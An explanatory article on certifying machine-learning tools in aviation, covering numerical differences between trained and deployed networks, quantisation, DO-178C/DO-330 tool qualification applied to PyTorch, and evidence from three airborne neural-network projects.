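# Qualifying machine learning training tools and verifying the deployed model

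## From trained weights to running software

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training framework, such as PyTorch, sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on example data, measuring the error in its answers, and changing each weight slightly to reduce that error. The result is the trained model. Aircraft systems and chatbots usually run an inference model, which is a version of the trained model that other software has converted, optimised and compiled for the target hardware (the processor on which the network runs in service).

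Networks are trained on one machine and run on another because training takes clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), while a computer on board an aircraft has limited power and memory and must finish each calculation in a predictable time. Geyer, Freitag and colleagues at Airbus (2024) describe in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* how this creates a problem for anyone who wants a network certified, because the two machines can do the same calculation and get different answers. Engineers test a network at several points before it enters service, and an early result is evidence about the final product only if the steps in between have changed nothing that matters.

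### One small network on its way to a chip

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, trained a toy network, a 12-layer image classifier, and ran it on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap single-board computers. After 30 training passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the network labelled 63.4% of the test images correctly.

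*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) notes that following a published training recipe exactly still produces slightly different weights, because machines round their arithmetic differently. After training, the developer freezes the weights and must switch off any layer behaviour meant only for training. Dropout, for example, disables random parts of the network during training and should do nothing afterwards. If it is left on, the deployed network's answers vary at random.

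Export writes the frozen network as a graph of standard operations, with the weights attached, in an exchange format that other programs can read. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra used the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. The exporter has to find an equivalent for every operation in the original, and a small mismatch, such as a difference in how two programs pad the edge of an image, produces a different function with the same weights. PyTorch's export function has an option to verify the result, but it is off by default.

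Next, a program rewrites the graph to make it faster. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running ONNX files, computes constant parts in advance, deletes redundant steps such as leftover dropout layers, and fuses neighbouring operations into one. All its optimisation levels are on by default. Most of these rewrites are algebraically exact but may not be exact in a computer's rounded arithmetic. A few are approximations even algebraically. ONNX Runtime's developers report that theirs made almost no difference to BERT, a language model, which scored 87.05 on a question-answering test with approximation and 87.03 without. That is one model on one test, and individual answers can change even when the average score does not.

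Quantisation, which stores or computes the numbers with fewer bits, comes after that in many pipelines. It needs some arithmetic of its own, below.

Finally, a deep-learning compiler or a runtime matches each operation in the graph to a kernel, a small program that performs that operation on a given chip. The choice can go wrong without anyone noticing. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tried to run two larger networks with the XNNPACK kernel library, the runtime accepted the request but used its ordinary kernels instead, without raising an error. They discovered this from the records of each run and discarded the comparison.

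### Eight bits for a weight

A trained model usually holds each weight as a floating-point number, the computer's version of scientific notation, in 32 or 16 bits. Eight-bit storage allows only 256 different values, so something has to map the weights onto a coarse grid of integers. In the symmetric scheme the grid is centred on zero. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) gives the rule in this form, where w is the weight, s the scale (the spacing of the grid) and q the stored integer:

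q = clip(round(w / s), −127, 127), and the recovered weight is s × q

The scale comes from the largest weight in the group. If the largest magnitude is 1.27, then s = 1.27 / 127 = 0.01. A weight of 0.504 becomes 50.4 after division, and the rule stores it as 50. The inference model reads it back as 0.50, and the error is 0.004. No weight inside the range can be off by more than half a step, here 0.005. (Some authors define the scale the other way up, as 100 rather than 0.01. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) is one such source, and mixing the two conventions is an easy mistake.)

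A single outlier weight of 12.7 would increase the group's step to 0.1 and the worst error for the other weights to 0.05. This is a reason to give each slice of a layer its own scale, as Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* allows. Using fewer bits also increases the error. NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* lists four-bit formats alongside the eight-bit ones. With four-bit integers running from −7 to 7, and without the outlier, the weight of 0.504 would come back as roughly 0.544, an error ten times as large as with eight bits.

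The values passed between layers also need scales. Because these values depend on the input, developers estimate the scales by running sample data through the network. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra used 200 images for their two larger networks. If an input in service pushes a value beyond the range seen in the sample, that value is clipped.

### Why the order of additions matters

According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a 32-bit floating-point number carries about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the representable numbers are 8 apart. So 100,000,001 doesn't exist in this format, and a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 rounds straight back to where it started. Hence:

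(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The numbers are the same in both lines. Only the order differs.

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, which fast hardware speeds up by adding many terms at once. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with four terms. A conventional processor adds them one after another. A processor that handles two numbers at a time adds the first to the third while adding the second to the fourth, then combines the two partial sums. Because the order of addition differs, the rounding can differ too.

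Besides order, the choice of instructions can change the result. Many chips can compute a × b + c either in one instruction, which rounds once, or in two, which round twice, and the compiler chooses between them. Some processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, while others keep them. On GPUs, the software may also time several algorithms for the same operation just before the first run and keep the fastest. Schlögl and colleagues ran one model on one input 33 times on a single NVIDIA P100 and got four different outputs because the selected algorithm kept changing. Across 75 hardware configurations, a fixed model and a fixed input produced up to 26 different outputs. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI chips, reports that one operation, when its input contained repeated indices, returned the same result every time on NVIDIA hardware but three different results over 10,000 runs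 on AMD hardware.

Most of these differences are tiny, and whether they change the label depends on how close the network's top two scores are. Schlögl and colleagues show an image, found by deliberate search, that two Intel processors labelled "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 and an AMD processor labelled "coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996. For an ordinary picture of a shirt, with a confidence of 0.987, the processors' results differed only in the eighth decimal place and the label was the same. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless while the leading answer is well ahead and becomes visible once it changes which answer leads.

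The Raspberry Pi results fit this picture, with a twist. In 32-bit arithmetic the four boards gave byte-identical outputs as long as they used the same ordinary kernels. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra kept the board and changed only the kernel library, all 1,000 test outputs changed, although not one label did. The 8-bit version was byte-identical everywhere, under both libraries. Integer addition is exact, so the order stops mattering. (Some Intel-type processors are an exception. One of their instructions caps intermediate sums at 32,767, and then it matters again which products go together.)

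The 8-bit version gave the same results every time it ran, but it labeled 27 of the 1,000 images differently from the 32-bit version.

### Four standards for "the same model"

Whether the inference model is still "the same" as the trained one therefore depends on the standard for sameness, and engineers use at least four.

The strictest standard is identical bits. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, call two networks f and f′ strictly equivalent if f(x) = f′(x) for every possible input x. Checking a single input is trivial, since a computer can compare the two outputs byte by byte, but making the outputs identical is harder. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish getting the same bits each time on one machine from getting them on different kinds of machine, and most frameworks' "deterministic mode" offers only the first.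 Their own software gets the same bits on different machines by forcing every chip to add in one fixed order, which makes it somewhat slower. Quantisation rules out identical bits almost by definition, at least between the trained model and its 8-bit version.

A looser standard requires the distance between f(x) and f′(x) to stay below a small tolerance ε for every input. This suits a network that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle. However, differences can add up across conversions. If four conversions each produce a model within 0.01 of the one before, the last model can be nearly 0.04 from the first. Even a difference within the tolerance can change a decision, as with the shirt that became a coat. Google publishes tests with tolerances for each operation, but says the nature of machine learning makes hard guarantees impossible.

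Under the third standard, the two models must make the same decisions, which are often what people care about, or keep the same stated properties. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give the example of one classifier that outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and another that outputs (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The numbers differ, but both classifiers rank the second class highest. Geyer and colleagues wanted 100% of decisions to match those of the 32-bit reference. Their 8-bit version of ResNet18, a well-known image classifier, matched on 85.80%, and an 8-bit network for handwritten digits matched on only 54.69%. The second match rate revealed a problem, but because recognizing digits is such an easy task, the cause may have been the particular file, which they took ready-made from a public collection, rather than 8-bit arithmetic as such.

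A stated property can also be a rule that the output must meet one condition whenever the input meets another. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, stress that such a rule can hold for a network in ideal arithmetic but fail once that network is quantized to 8 bits. European aviation objectives call for developers to show that conversion has left the stated properties intact, a requirement known as property preservation.

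The first three standards don't quite fit a chatbot. A large language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then usually draws one at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt in two ways without any fault. A fourth standard, the same statistical behaviour, requires both versions to give every possible reply to a prompt the same probability. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of this that compares a batch of replies from each version. A pass is weak evidence against subtle differences. With ten samples per prompt, the test usually caught 8-bit versions but had much less power to tell 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. An auditor who also controls the random draw can require both versions to produce the same reply from the same random seed. *DiFR* (2025) separates this stronger check from a comparison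 of distributions.

These are claims about all inputs, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from samples. Automated proof can cover every input, but the method that Eleftheriadis and colleagues tried in 2022 could not handle even the usual networks for recognizing handwritten digits.

### Assurance levels and trust in tools

The amount of evidence needed depends on what a failure would do. Civil aviation assigns each function of an aircraft a design assurance level, which sets the rigour that developers must apply. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major and D for minor ones, and E for functions with no effect on safety. The level depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of how complex the software is. A network that recommends films to passengers could be level E, while the same architecture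 in the flight controls could be level A, and its developers would have to show the regulator far more analysis, testing and independent review.

Tools complicate this because a compiler isn't installed on the aircraft, but any error it introduces into the program is. Engineers can review and test everything the compiler produces, which should reveal its faults and lets them assume little about the compiler itself. Or they can trust the tool and skip some of those checks, but then they need evidence about the tool. Gathering that evidence is called tool qualification, and aviation has a standard for it, DO-330.

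Machine learning makes both approaches harder, though not equally. A converter or compiler starts from a trained model that serves as a reference, so engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and apply one of the four standards. A training framework has no such reference, because nobody knows what a given weight should be. Reviewers therefore can't spot a wrong weight by inspection, and a slightly faulty training calculation may still produce a network that passes most of its tests.

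Engineers still need to know how far they can trust the software that trains a network, and how to show that the deployed model behaves like the one they tested.

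## Applying aviation's tool qualification rule to a training framework

In aviation, the amount of evidence a tool needs depends on which checks its users want to skip. The rules for airborne software are in DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following DO-178C is an acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, though not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps its own text, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, in line with the FAA's as far as practicable.

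DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool when it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies the tool's output. The purpose of qualification is to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the processes it replaces, according to the standard's text quoted in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from LDRA, which makes testing tools. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) explains that a tool needs no qualification if engineers verify its output against every applicable objective.

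The rigour then depends on how a fault in the tool could reach the aircraft. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could introduce an error there, usually illustrated by a code generator, which turns a design model into source code. Criterion 3 covers a tool that can only fail to notice an error, such as a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 2 covers a checking tool whose result developers also use to justify dropping an activity other than the one the tool automates. Suppose a program proves that a piece of code never divides by zero. Criterion 3 applies if the team only skips its manual search for such divisions, and criterion 2 applies if it also leaves out some tests because of the proof. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that criterion 2 requires more rigour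 because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking and the team has removed one.

The FAA circular gives the resulting levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and its result justifies dropping another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
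| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Developers qualify a tool only for one particular system, so they cannot buy one that is already qualified for every system. They must declare the tool's use in the certification plan.

### What the user and the developer have to show

DO-330 sets out the work for each level. It calls for plans, requirements, tests and records for the tool, much as DO-178C does for airborne software, and divides the work between the team that uses the tool and the team that built it.

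The user first writes operational requirements, which state what the project needs the tool to do. The developer refines these into tool requirements. The user may ignore functions the project doesn't need, but the tool requirements must describe every function the tool has, and someone must check that the unneeded ones do no harm. The tool requirements must also cover how the tool can fail and how it should respond to avoid producing wrong output.

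After the developer has tested the tool, the user installs it where the project will run it and tests it there. The user also validates it by checking whether the operational requirements are complete enough for the credit claimed and whether the running tool meets the project's needs, including unwritten ones. At TQL-5, the user can do all of this without records from the developer, but TQL-4 and above involve the developer's own requirements and test evidence. At every level, someone has to review the tool's known problems.

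Most tools rely on software that their developers didn't write, such as routines for handling files or memory. DO-330 calls these external components and requires the tool's design description to identify them. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers verify this description and the interfaces. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise each external function the tool uses.

Developers build off-the-shelf tools before a particular user has any requirements. DO-330 therefore lets the developer write generic requirements and verify the tool against them. The user adds the project's own needs and limits and validates the tool against the combined set. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* describes a commercial kit along these lines, with plans, operational requirements and automated tests that users rerun on their own machines.

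A later project can reuse the qualification evidence if the tool's version, requirements and environment are the same and the required qualification level is no higher. A new workstation requires only checks by the user. With a new version of the tool, someone has to analyse what changed and repeat the affected tests.

In return, developers get certification credit, which DO-330 describes in most detail for code generators. The generator's requirements contain every rule for translating a design model into source code. Reviewers check the rules, and the generator is tested to confirm that it follows them. Developers may then skip most of the review of the generated code, but they must still measure its worst-case running time and memory use and confirm that the generator processed every input file. If they also test the generator on a representative set of design models, they can drop some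 of the tests they would otherwise repeat for every version of the airborne software. Pothon stresses that developers cannot drop these tests if they verify the generator's output instead of qualifying the generator.

The credit covers only the translation from model to code. As Pothon puts it, "What is in the model is in the code", so a qualified generator will accurately translate even a bad design.

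### The rule applied to a level C function

Suppose a company uses PyTorch to train an image classifier for a DAL C function, one whose failure would be major. The weights will be part of the software on the aircraft, and an error in PyTorch could change them, so Criterion 1 applies. At level C, that means TQL-3.

The company could avoid qualifying PyTorch by verifying its output, but that output is millions of weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain why DO-178C's usual methods fail on them. Reviewers can't trace a weight to the requirement it serves. Measuring how much of the source code the tests exercise reveals untested functions in ordinary software, but it doesn't help here. The paper cites a finding that one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of a network's code, because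 the code is simple and the weights determine the behaviour. So the company would have to qualify PyTorch at TQL-3 or persuade the regulator to accept another kind of evidence.

PyTorch is often also used to load the data and compute the test score. A routine that only computes scores is a checking tool, for which TQL-5 would be enough at level C. DO-330 allows different levels for different functions of one tool if a protection mechanism keeps the less trusted functions from affecting the others. Such protection would be hard to show here because training and scoring run on the same kernels. A build with only the operations this classifier needs would at least reduce the number of functions to describe and test.

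Stating what the training framework should produce is harder still. A code generator has a rule for each element of a design. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, lists "specifiability" among the obstacles because it is hard to capture the complete behaviour of a model learned from, say, millions of images. The company could instead require that, given specified data, architecture, starting weights and settings, the framework must apply a specified update rule a set number of times. A tester can check that requirement, but meeting it doesn't show whether the resulting classifier is any good.

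On NVIDIA chips, PyTorch passes much of its heaviest arithmetic to closed-source NVIDIA libraries such as cuDNN. These are external components, and DO-330's additional checks for such components apply only at TQL-1 and TQL-2. For a level C function, the standard would therefore require no special review of the software that does most of the calculating. This is reasonable for a code generator, whose external components open files and allocate memory, but less so for a training framework, where they compute the weights.

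New versions of PyTorch appear every few months, and each one counts as a change to the tool. The company can keep one version for the whole project, but that version will still have the faults that later ones correct. The company would have to sort through thousands of publicly reported problems to find the ones that matter. It would also have to consider the compilers that build PyTorch, since DO-330 applies the same qualification level to any tool that could introduce an error into the tool under qualification.

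Wide use doesn't easily make up for this. DO-330 accepts service history as evidence, and Pothon thinks the argument may work better for tools than for airborne software. His example is a checking tool that moves from TQL-5 to TQL-4 after records show that some other verification activities never found an error. But a fault in a training framework that makes every network slightly worse would not appear in such records.

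Finally, training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two correct runs give two different networks. Testers can make a run repeatable by fixing the random seed and using the framework's deterministic mode on one machine, but this doesn't show that the framework trained the network correctly.

### Correct training and good weights

A network with a single weight w shows how much these two things can differ. It multiplies its input x by w, and its only training example pairs x = 3 with the correct output 5. The error, L(w) = (3w − 5)², is smallest when w = 5/3, or about 1.667.

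Say training starts at w = 2. The gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with w, is 2 × 3 × (3 × 2 − 5) = 6. With a learning rate of 0.01 the framework should subtract 0.06 and arrive at 1.94. A tester can confirm the gradient independently by moving the weight slightly in both directions:

(L(2.001) − L(1.999)) / 0.002 = (1.006009 − 0.994009) / 0.002 = 6

If a bug drops the factor of 2, the gradient comes out as 3 and the new weight as 1.97. The test catches the bug, but the weight still moves in the right direction and will settle at 1.667 after enough steps. If instead the framework has no bugs but someone labelled the data 15 instead of 5, the framework will pass every qualification test and still train the weight to 5.

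When a real network with millions of weights is trained for a limited number of steps, a wrong gradient can noticeably change the result. But qualifying the framework could only show that it applied the update rule correctly, so evidence that the weights are good has to come from the data and from tests of the trained model.

It may also be possible to check the training without qualifying the framework. Pothon describes an arrangement with two code generators and a program that compares their results. The generator that writes the flight software stays unqualified, and the other generator and the comparison program need only TQL-5 if the credit is limited to checking the code. This is his own reading, and a forum of aviation software specialists couldn't agree on the subject. In a related study for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) looked at whether developers could qualify a small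 program that checks proofs rather than the much more complex one that produces them.

Comparing two frameworks one training step at a time might work. A slow, simple reference program could take the saved weights and data for a sample of steps, recompute each update, and check that PyTorch's result falls within a tolerance. Comparing the finished weights wouldn't work, because rounding differences grow during training and two correct frameworks would produce different weights. The reference program would have to avoid PyTorch's libraries, since Pothon doesn't count two tools as independent if they share code. This check would have caught the missing factor of 2 but not the wrong label.

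### Extending the criteria to data tools

The three criteria, read literally, don't cover a program that labels or sorts training images, because it neither writes nor verifies airborne software. Its errors, such as a wrong label, can still reach the aircraft through the model's weights.

Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, propose extending the qualification criteria to tools that manage data and tools that train models. They start from DO-330 and from DO-200B, aviation's standard for handling aeronautical data. They also propose using tool qualification to compensate for some known gaps in verifying machine learning. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also names DO-200B as a possible basis for managing training data. Dmitriev and two other members of the joint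 working group on machine learning standards have since discussed tool qualification and data quality in the group's video series, EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation*.

There is a strong case for including data tools, because otherwise a program that mislabels a tenth of the images would need less scrutiny than one that checks the indentation of source code. It is less clear how much verification of the trained model a qualified training framework could replace. A code generator earns its credit because its rules link each piece of code to a piece of the design. In training, every weight depends on the whole data set, so reviewers could not trace a weight to a requirement even if the framework were qualified at TQL-1. They would know to look for the cause of odd behaviour in the data or the design rather than the framework, which is useful but much less than a code generator's users get.

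### Training as a way of writing requirements

In their 2022 paper, Dmitriev and colleagues instead move training out of the software process. Systems engineers train the network and hand it to the software engineers as a finished design. A network consists mostly of simple arithmetic, so it is detailed enough to serve as low-level requirements, the kind from which programmers write code directly. The software engineers then implement the network much as they would a design drawn in modelling software.

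This makes the training framework's output a specification instead of airborne software, so criterion 1 would apply more naturally to whatever tool turns that specification into code.

The plan works for level D because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything. Engineers write readable requirements for the function, such as how often it must detect a sign, and test against those. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel go through the level D objectives one by one and conclude that developers can meet all of them. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, the same three researchers tried the method on a runway sign classifier and again claimed compliance only for the level D version.

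At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply. Reviewers must show that these requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable and that the tests cover them, which they can't do for a set of weights. If developers instead treat the weights as a parameter file, like a configuration table, DO-178C requires them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network.

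The plan also leaves someone responsible for the weights. DO-178C assumes that the systems engineers have made sure the requirements are right. When an engineer draws a control system in modelling software, other engineers can read the drawing and object to it, so faults in the modelling software matter less. Nobody can review weights this way, so if PyTorch has corrupted them, the software engineers will implement the corrupted version exactly and their tests will confirm that they did. This may be an acceptable risk for a level D function. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which builds on this work, also stays at level D.

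### Qualification in proportion to credit

EASA covers the qualification of training environments in one sentence of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out objectives that the agency expects to turn into formal guidance. Under objective LM-03, applicants should state in writing what credit they want to claim for the training environment, and then qualify the environment "accordingly". LM-03 has no anticipated means of compliance, though most of the neighbouring objectives do.

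DO-178C's own logic can be applied to a training framework roughly as follows. A company might take no credit from the training environment, treat the weights as if they had come from an unknown source, and do all its verification on the inference model running on the target hardware. It would then have little to qualify. A company that submits a test score computed by PyTorch relies on the scoring code and would need something like TQL-5 for it. A company that wants to leave out tests on the grounds that training ran correctly is claiming the sort of credit that code generators get, and should expect TQL-3 for a level C function.

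Other objectives also deal with the training environment. Applicants should identify its hardware and software (LM-02), provide evidence that the training process is reproducible (LM-07-SL), and analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when the data or the random starting weights change (LM-11). EASA suggests mostly statistical methods for these, such as training on different samples of the data and looking at the spread of results. These methods address randomness without requiring bit-identical results, but they are weak evidence about the tool because runs with the same bug can still agree closely.

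LM-03 is the most workable of the three approaches because it doesn't require qualifying all of PyTorch just because PyTorch produced the weights. It is also the least finished, because EASA doesn't say which credits are available or what "accordingly" means at each assurance level. An applicant would have to negotiate both.

### Errors that testing would miss

The no-credit option depends on testing being able to replace trust in the tool, and to a large extent it can. A test measures the weights regardless of how they were produced, and many training faults will show up as a poor score. DO-330 discusses when developers may argue for a lower TQL, and one consideration is how likely other activities are to catch the same errors. Pothon doubts that the argument will be easy to use in practice.

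A test set can miss rare failures. Suppose a training fault makes the classifier fail on one input in 10,000. A test set of 3,000 independently chosen images has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of those inputs. Engineers would need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Mathematical guarantees don't fill the gap yet. EASA gives a standard formula for how much worse a model's error rate could be in service than in training:

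gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If d and n are both one million and δ is 0.05, the formula gives 0.83, so a network that made no mistakes in training could be wrong on up to 83% of new inputs. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 would take more than 120 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and says that engineers can get tighter ones from a large, separate test set.

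Some faults affect both the model and the test. If a labelling program confuses two kinds of sign in both the training and the test images, the classifier learns the confusion and its wrong answers are marked correct. If the program that divides the data lets training images into the test set, the score rises because the network is being tested on images it was trained on. EASA requires that the two sets share no data points, but a company that uses a program to separate them depends on that program to meet the requirement.

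Shared kernels can hide an error in a similar way. Suppose PyTorch handled the edges of images wrongly. The network would adapt to this during training and score well in PyTorch, because the test would contain the same mistake. Its accuracy might not fall until it ran on the aircraft, where different software handles the edges correctly. Testing the inference model on the target hardware would reveal the drop.

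Other faults make the network more fragile without changing its average score. Developers often rotate or darken training images at random so that the network can handle unusual views. If that step silently fails to run, the network may do just as well on ordinary test images but worse in poor light. EASA's objectives include separate robustness tests for such conditions, but engineers must first identify which conditions to test.

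A test set may also need to be replaced. EASA warns that when engineers respond to a poor result by changing the data or the settings, they may invalidate the test set. The same could happen to a company that retrains with each new PyTorch release and keeps adjusting until the score recovers.

For a level C function, the company would probably gain more from qualifying the programs that label, divide and score its data than from qualifying all of PyTorch to TQL-3. The tests may catch an error in PyTorch's training code, but errors in the data programs can make those tests unreliable.

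## Three airborne neural networks and the evidence behind them

Published aviation projects have mostly tried to avoid the need to qualify the training framework. A runway sign classifier runs two networks and discards their answers when they disagree. A runway detector comes from a training run that engineers can repeat exactly. For a function that recommends cruising altitudes, Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on the evidence the company would have to provide. None of the published accounts reports a qualified training framework.

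### Two networks and a monitor

The level D sign classifier only told pilots which signs its camera had seen. Another version would warn the crew, or brake automatically, when the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance. This function is level C because its failure would be more serious. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) kept the original network for this version and added a second one, as different from the first as they could make it.

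The old network, YOLOv2, finds and classifies signs in a single pass. The team trained it in MATLAB on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The new one, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain a sign and then classifies them. A different person built it in Python with PyTorch, using images from another simulator, X-Plane.

A monitor compares the two answers. Each network reports a type of sign and draws a box around it. If the types match and the boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on the first network's answer, and otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The measure of overlap is

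overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The team set the threshold at 0.32, which is fairly lenient. Two equal square boxes would still pass if one sat half a width to the side of the other, because their overlap would be one third.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They ran both networks on the FlightGear test images, found an average overlap of 0.66, and fitted a beta distribution (a curve for values between 0 and 1) with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. Under that curve slightly less than 2% of pairs fall below 0.32, and a stricter threshold of about 0.39 would also have met the target. (The printed standard deviation of 0.54 is impossible for values between 0 and 1. The curve's parameters imply 0.15.)

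Availability measures how often the system gives an answer. The paper doesn't report how often a wrong answer gets past the monitor.

### How two level D networks support a level C function

In aviation, a function has one assurance level, and each item (the hardware or software that carries out the function) has its own, according to The Air Current's glossary of certification terms. Developers can argue for a lower level for each item than for the function if the system shows a wrong sign only when two independent items make the same mistake at the same moment. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treat each network as level D inside a level C system. The monitor has no second item to back it up, but it is a short comparison that engineers can specify and test like any other software.

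This gets them past the objectives that had stopped them at level D. Of the 23 objectives they analysed for level C, they met 14 directly. They covered another four, on testing the executable code, by testing the networks as models rather than on the target hardware. They cite the two-network architecture as justification for the remaining five, which include tracing the design to requirements and measuring test coverage.

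A regulator might not accept the step down to level D. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that EASA does not allow a reduction in assurance merely because a machine learning component is part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues could answer that their reduction is based on redundancy instead, but they would have to show that the two networks fail independently.

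### Do different frameworks fail independently?

Small departures from independence can make joint errors much more common. Suppose each network is wrong on 1% of images and, as a worst case, that their wrong answers always match. If the errors are independent, both networks are wrong together on 0.01% of images. If a tenth of each network's errors come from a cause that affects both, the figure rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

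MATLAB and PyTorch are separate products, but both can use NVIDIA's cuDNN library for heavy arithmetic when they train on NVIDIA chips. The paper doesn't name the training hardware. If both networks were trained using cuDNN, their training tools wouldn't be independent under Pothon's rule, which excludes tools that share code. The requirements call for different electronic hardware in the aircraft, which would help with faults in service, but the tests didn't include that hardware.

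A faulty shared kernel would get a wrong sign past the monitor only if it made two networks with different layers and weights report that sign in roughly the same place. It seems plausible that the fault would usually make them disagree, in which case the monitor would suppress the output, but nobody on the project measured this. The argument is weaker for missed signs, which are the dangerous error for a system that is supposed to brake at a holding position. If a fault makes both networks slightly worse at picking out faint signs, both may report nothing, and the monitor has no disagreement to detect.

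Shared errors are more likely to come from the data than from the libraries. The team drew its two sets of images from different simulators and kept them in separate repositories, but both sets had to meet the same written requirements. These list three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day (morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk). They don't include night, so neither network had to learn to recognize signs at night.

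The team could test independence directly by counting the images that both networks get wrong and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. They would need many more errors to do this. The second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images, which suggests that the images were easy.

Dmitriev and colleagues built a tool for checking the data. It tags each image with the conditions it shows, links the tags to the written requirements and counts the images for each. The counts show reviewers where there is little data. One listing has 228 images in fair weather and 48 in snow. The team lists qualifying such traceability tools as future work, which is the paper's only plan for tool qualification. The paper mentions DO-330 once, in a count of objectives. This looks like a mistake for DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, whose objectives the accompanying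 table lists. For the frameworks, dissimilarity has to take the place of qualification.

### What a repeatable training run proves

Xwing, which was developing autonomous cargo aircraft, used a single network to find the runway in camera images during landing. Its engineers describe the project in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. They trained the detector in PyTorch's deterministic mode and saved the code, the versions of all its software dependencies and the hardware configuration for every run. They also recommend recording the starting weights and random seeds. With all of these fixed, a second run should produce the same weights, though the paper reports no comparison of two runs.

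If the weights match, engineers know that these data, this code and these settings produced this model. That rules out a mislabelled file or a later change to the weights, and makes a temporary hardware fault during training very unlikely. Repeatable training also helps with debugging, because an engineer can change one setting and know that any difference in the result comes from that change.

A matching second run can't reveal framework bugs or wrong labels, because it would repeat them. It also can't show whether a different random seed would have given a worse detector. Xwing's record also omits the network's earlier training, since the engineers started from weights that others had trained on two large public image collections, ImageNet and COCO. They recommend the same traceability for such weights, but a small company can hardly repeat training that a large one did on expensive cloud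 machines.

The Xwing engineers argue that the only development outputs certification needs are the finished model (its architecture, settings and weights) and a test set that the developers have never seen. Their case doesn't rest on repeatability. They describe tracing the rest of development as "healthy" practice that may be less critical. In effect, they take the no-credit option under EASA's LM-03.

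Everything then depends on testing the finished model, and Xwing chose the right model to test. Engineers convert the network with a tool such as NVIDIA's TensorRT, then compute the final scores on the resulting inference model. The paper justifies quantisation during conversion on the grounds that the conversion is deterministic and that the final scores come from the converted model. Only the second is a good reason, since a deterministic converter can make the same mistake every time.

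The amount of testing is more of a problem. Xwing's hazard analysis allows the detector one failure in 10,000 approaches. The test set has 3,488 images, but they come from only nine flights, and images from the same landing look much alike. If each flight made one approach, nine approaches without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of 28% at 95% confidence.

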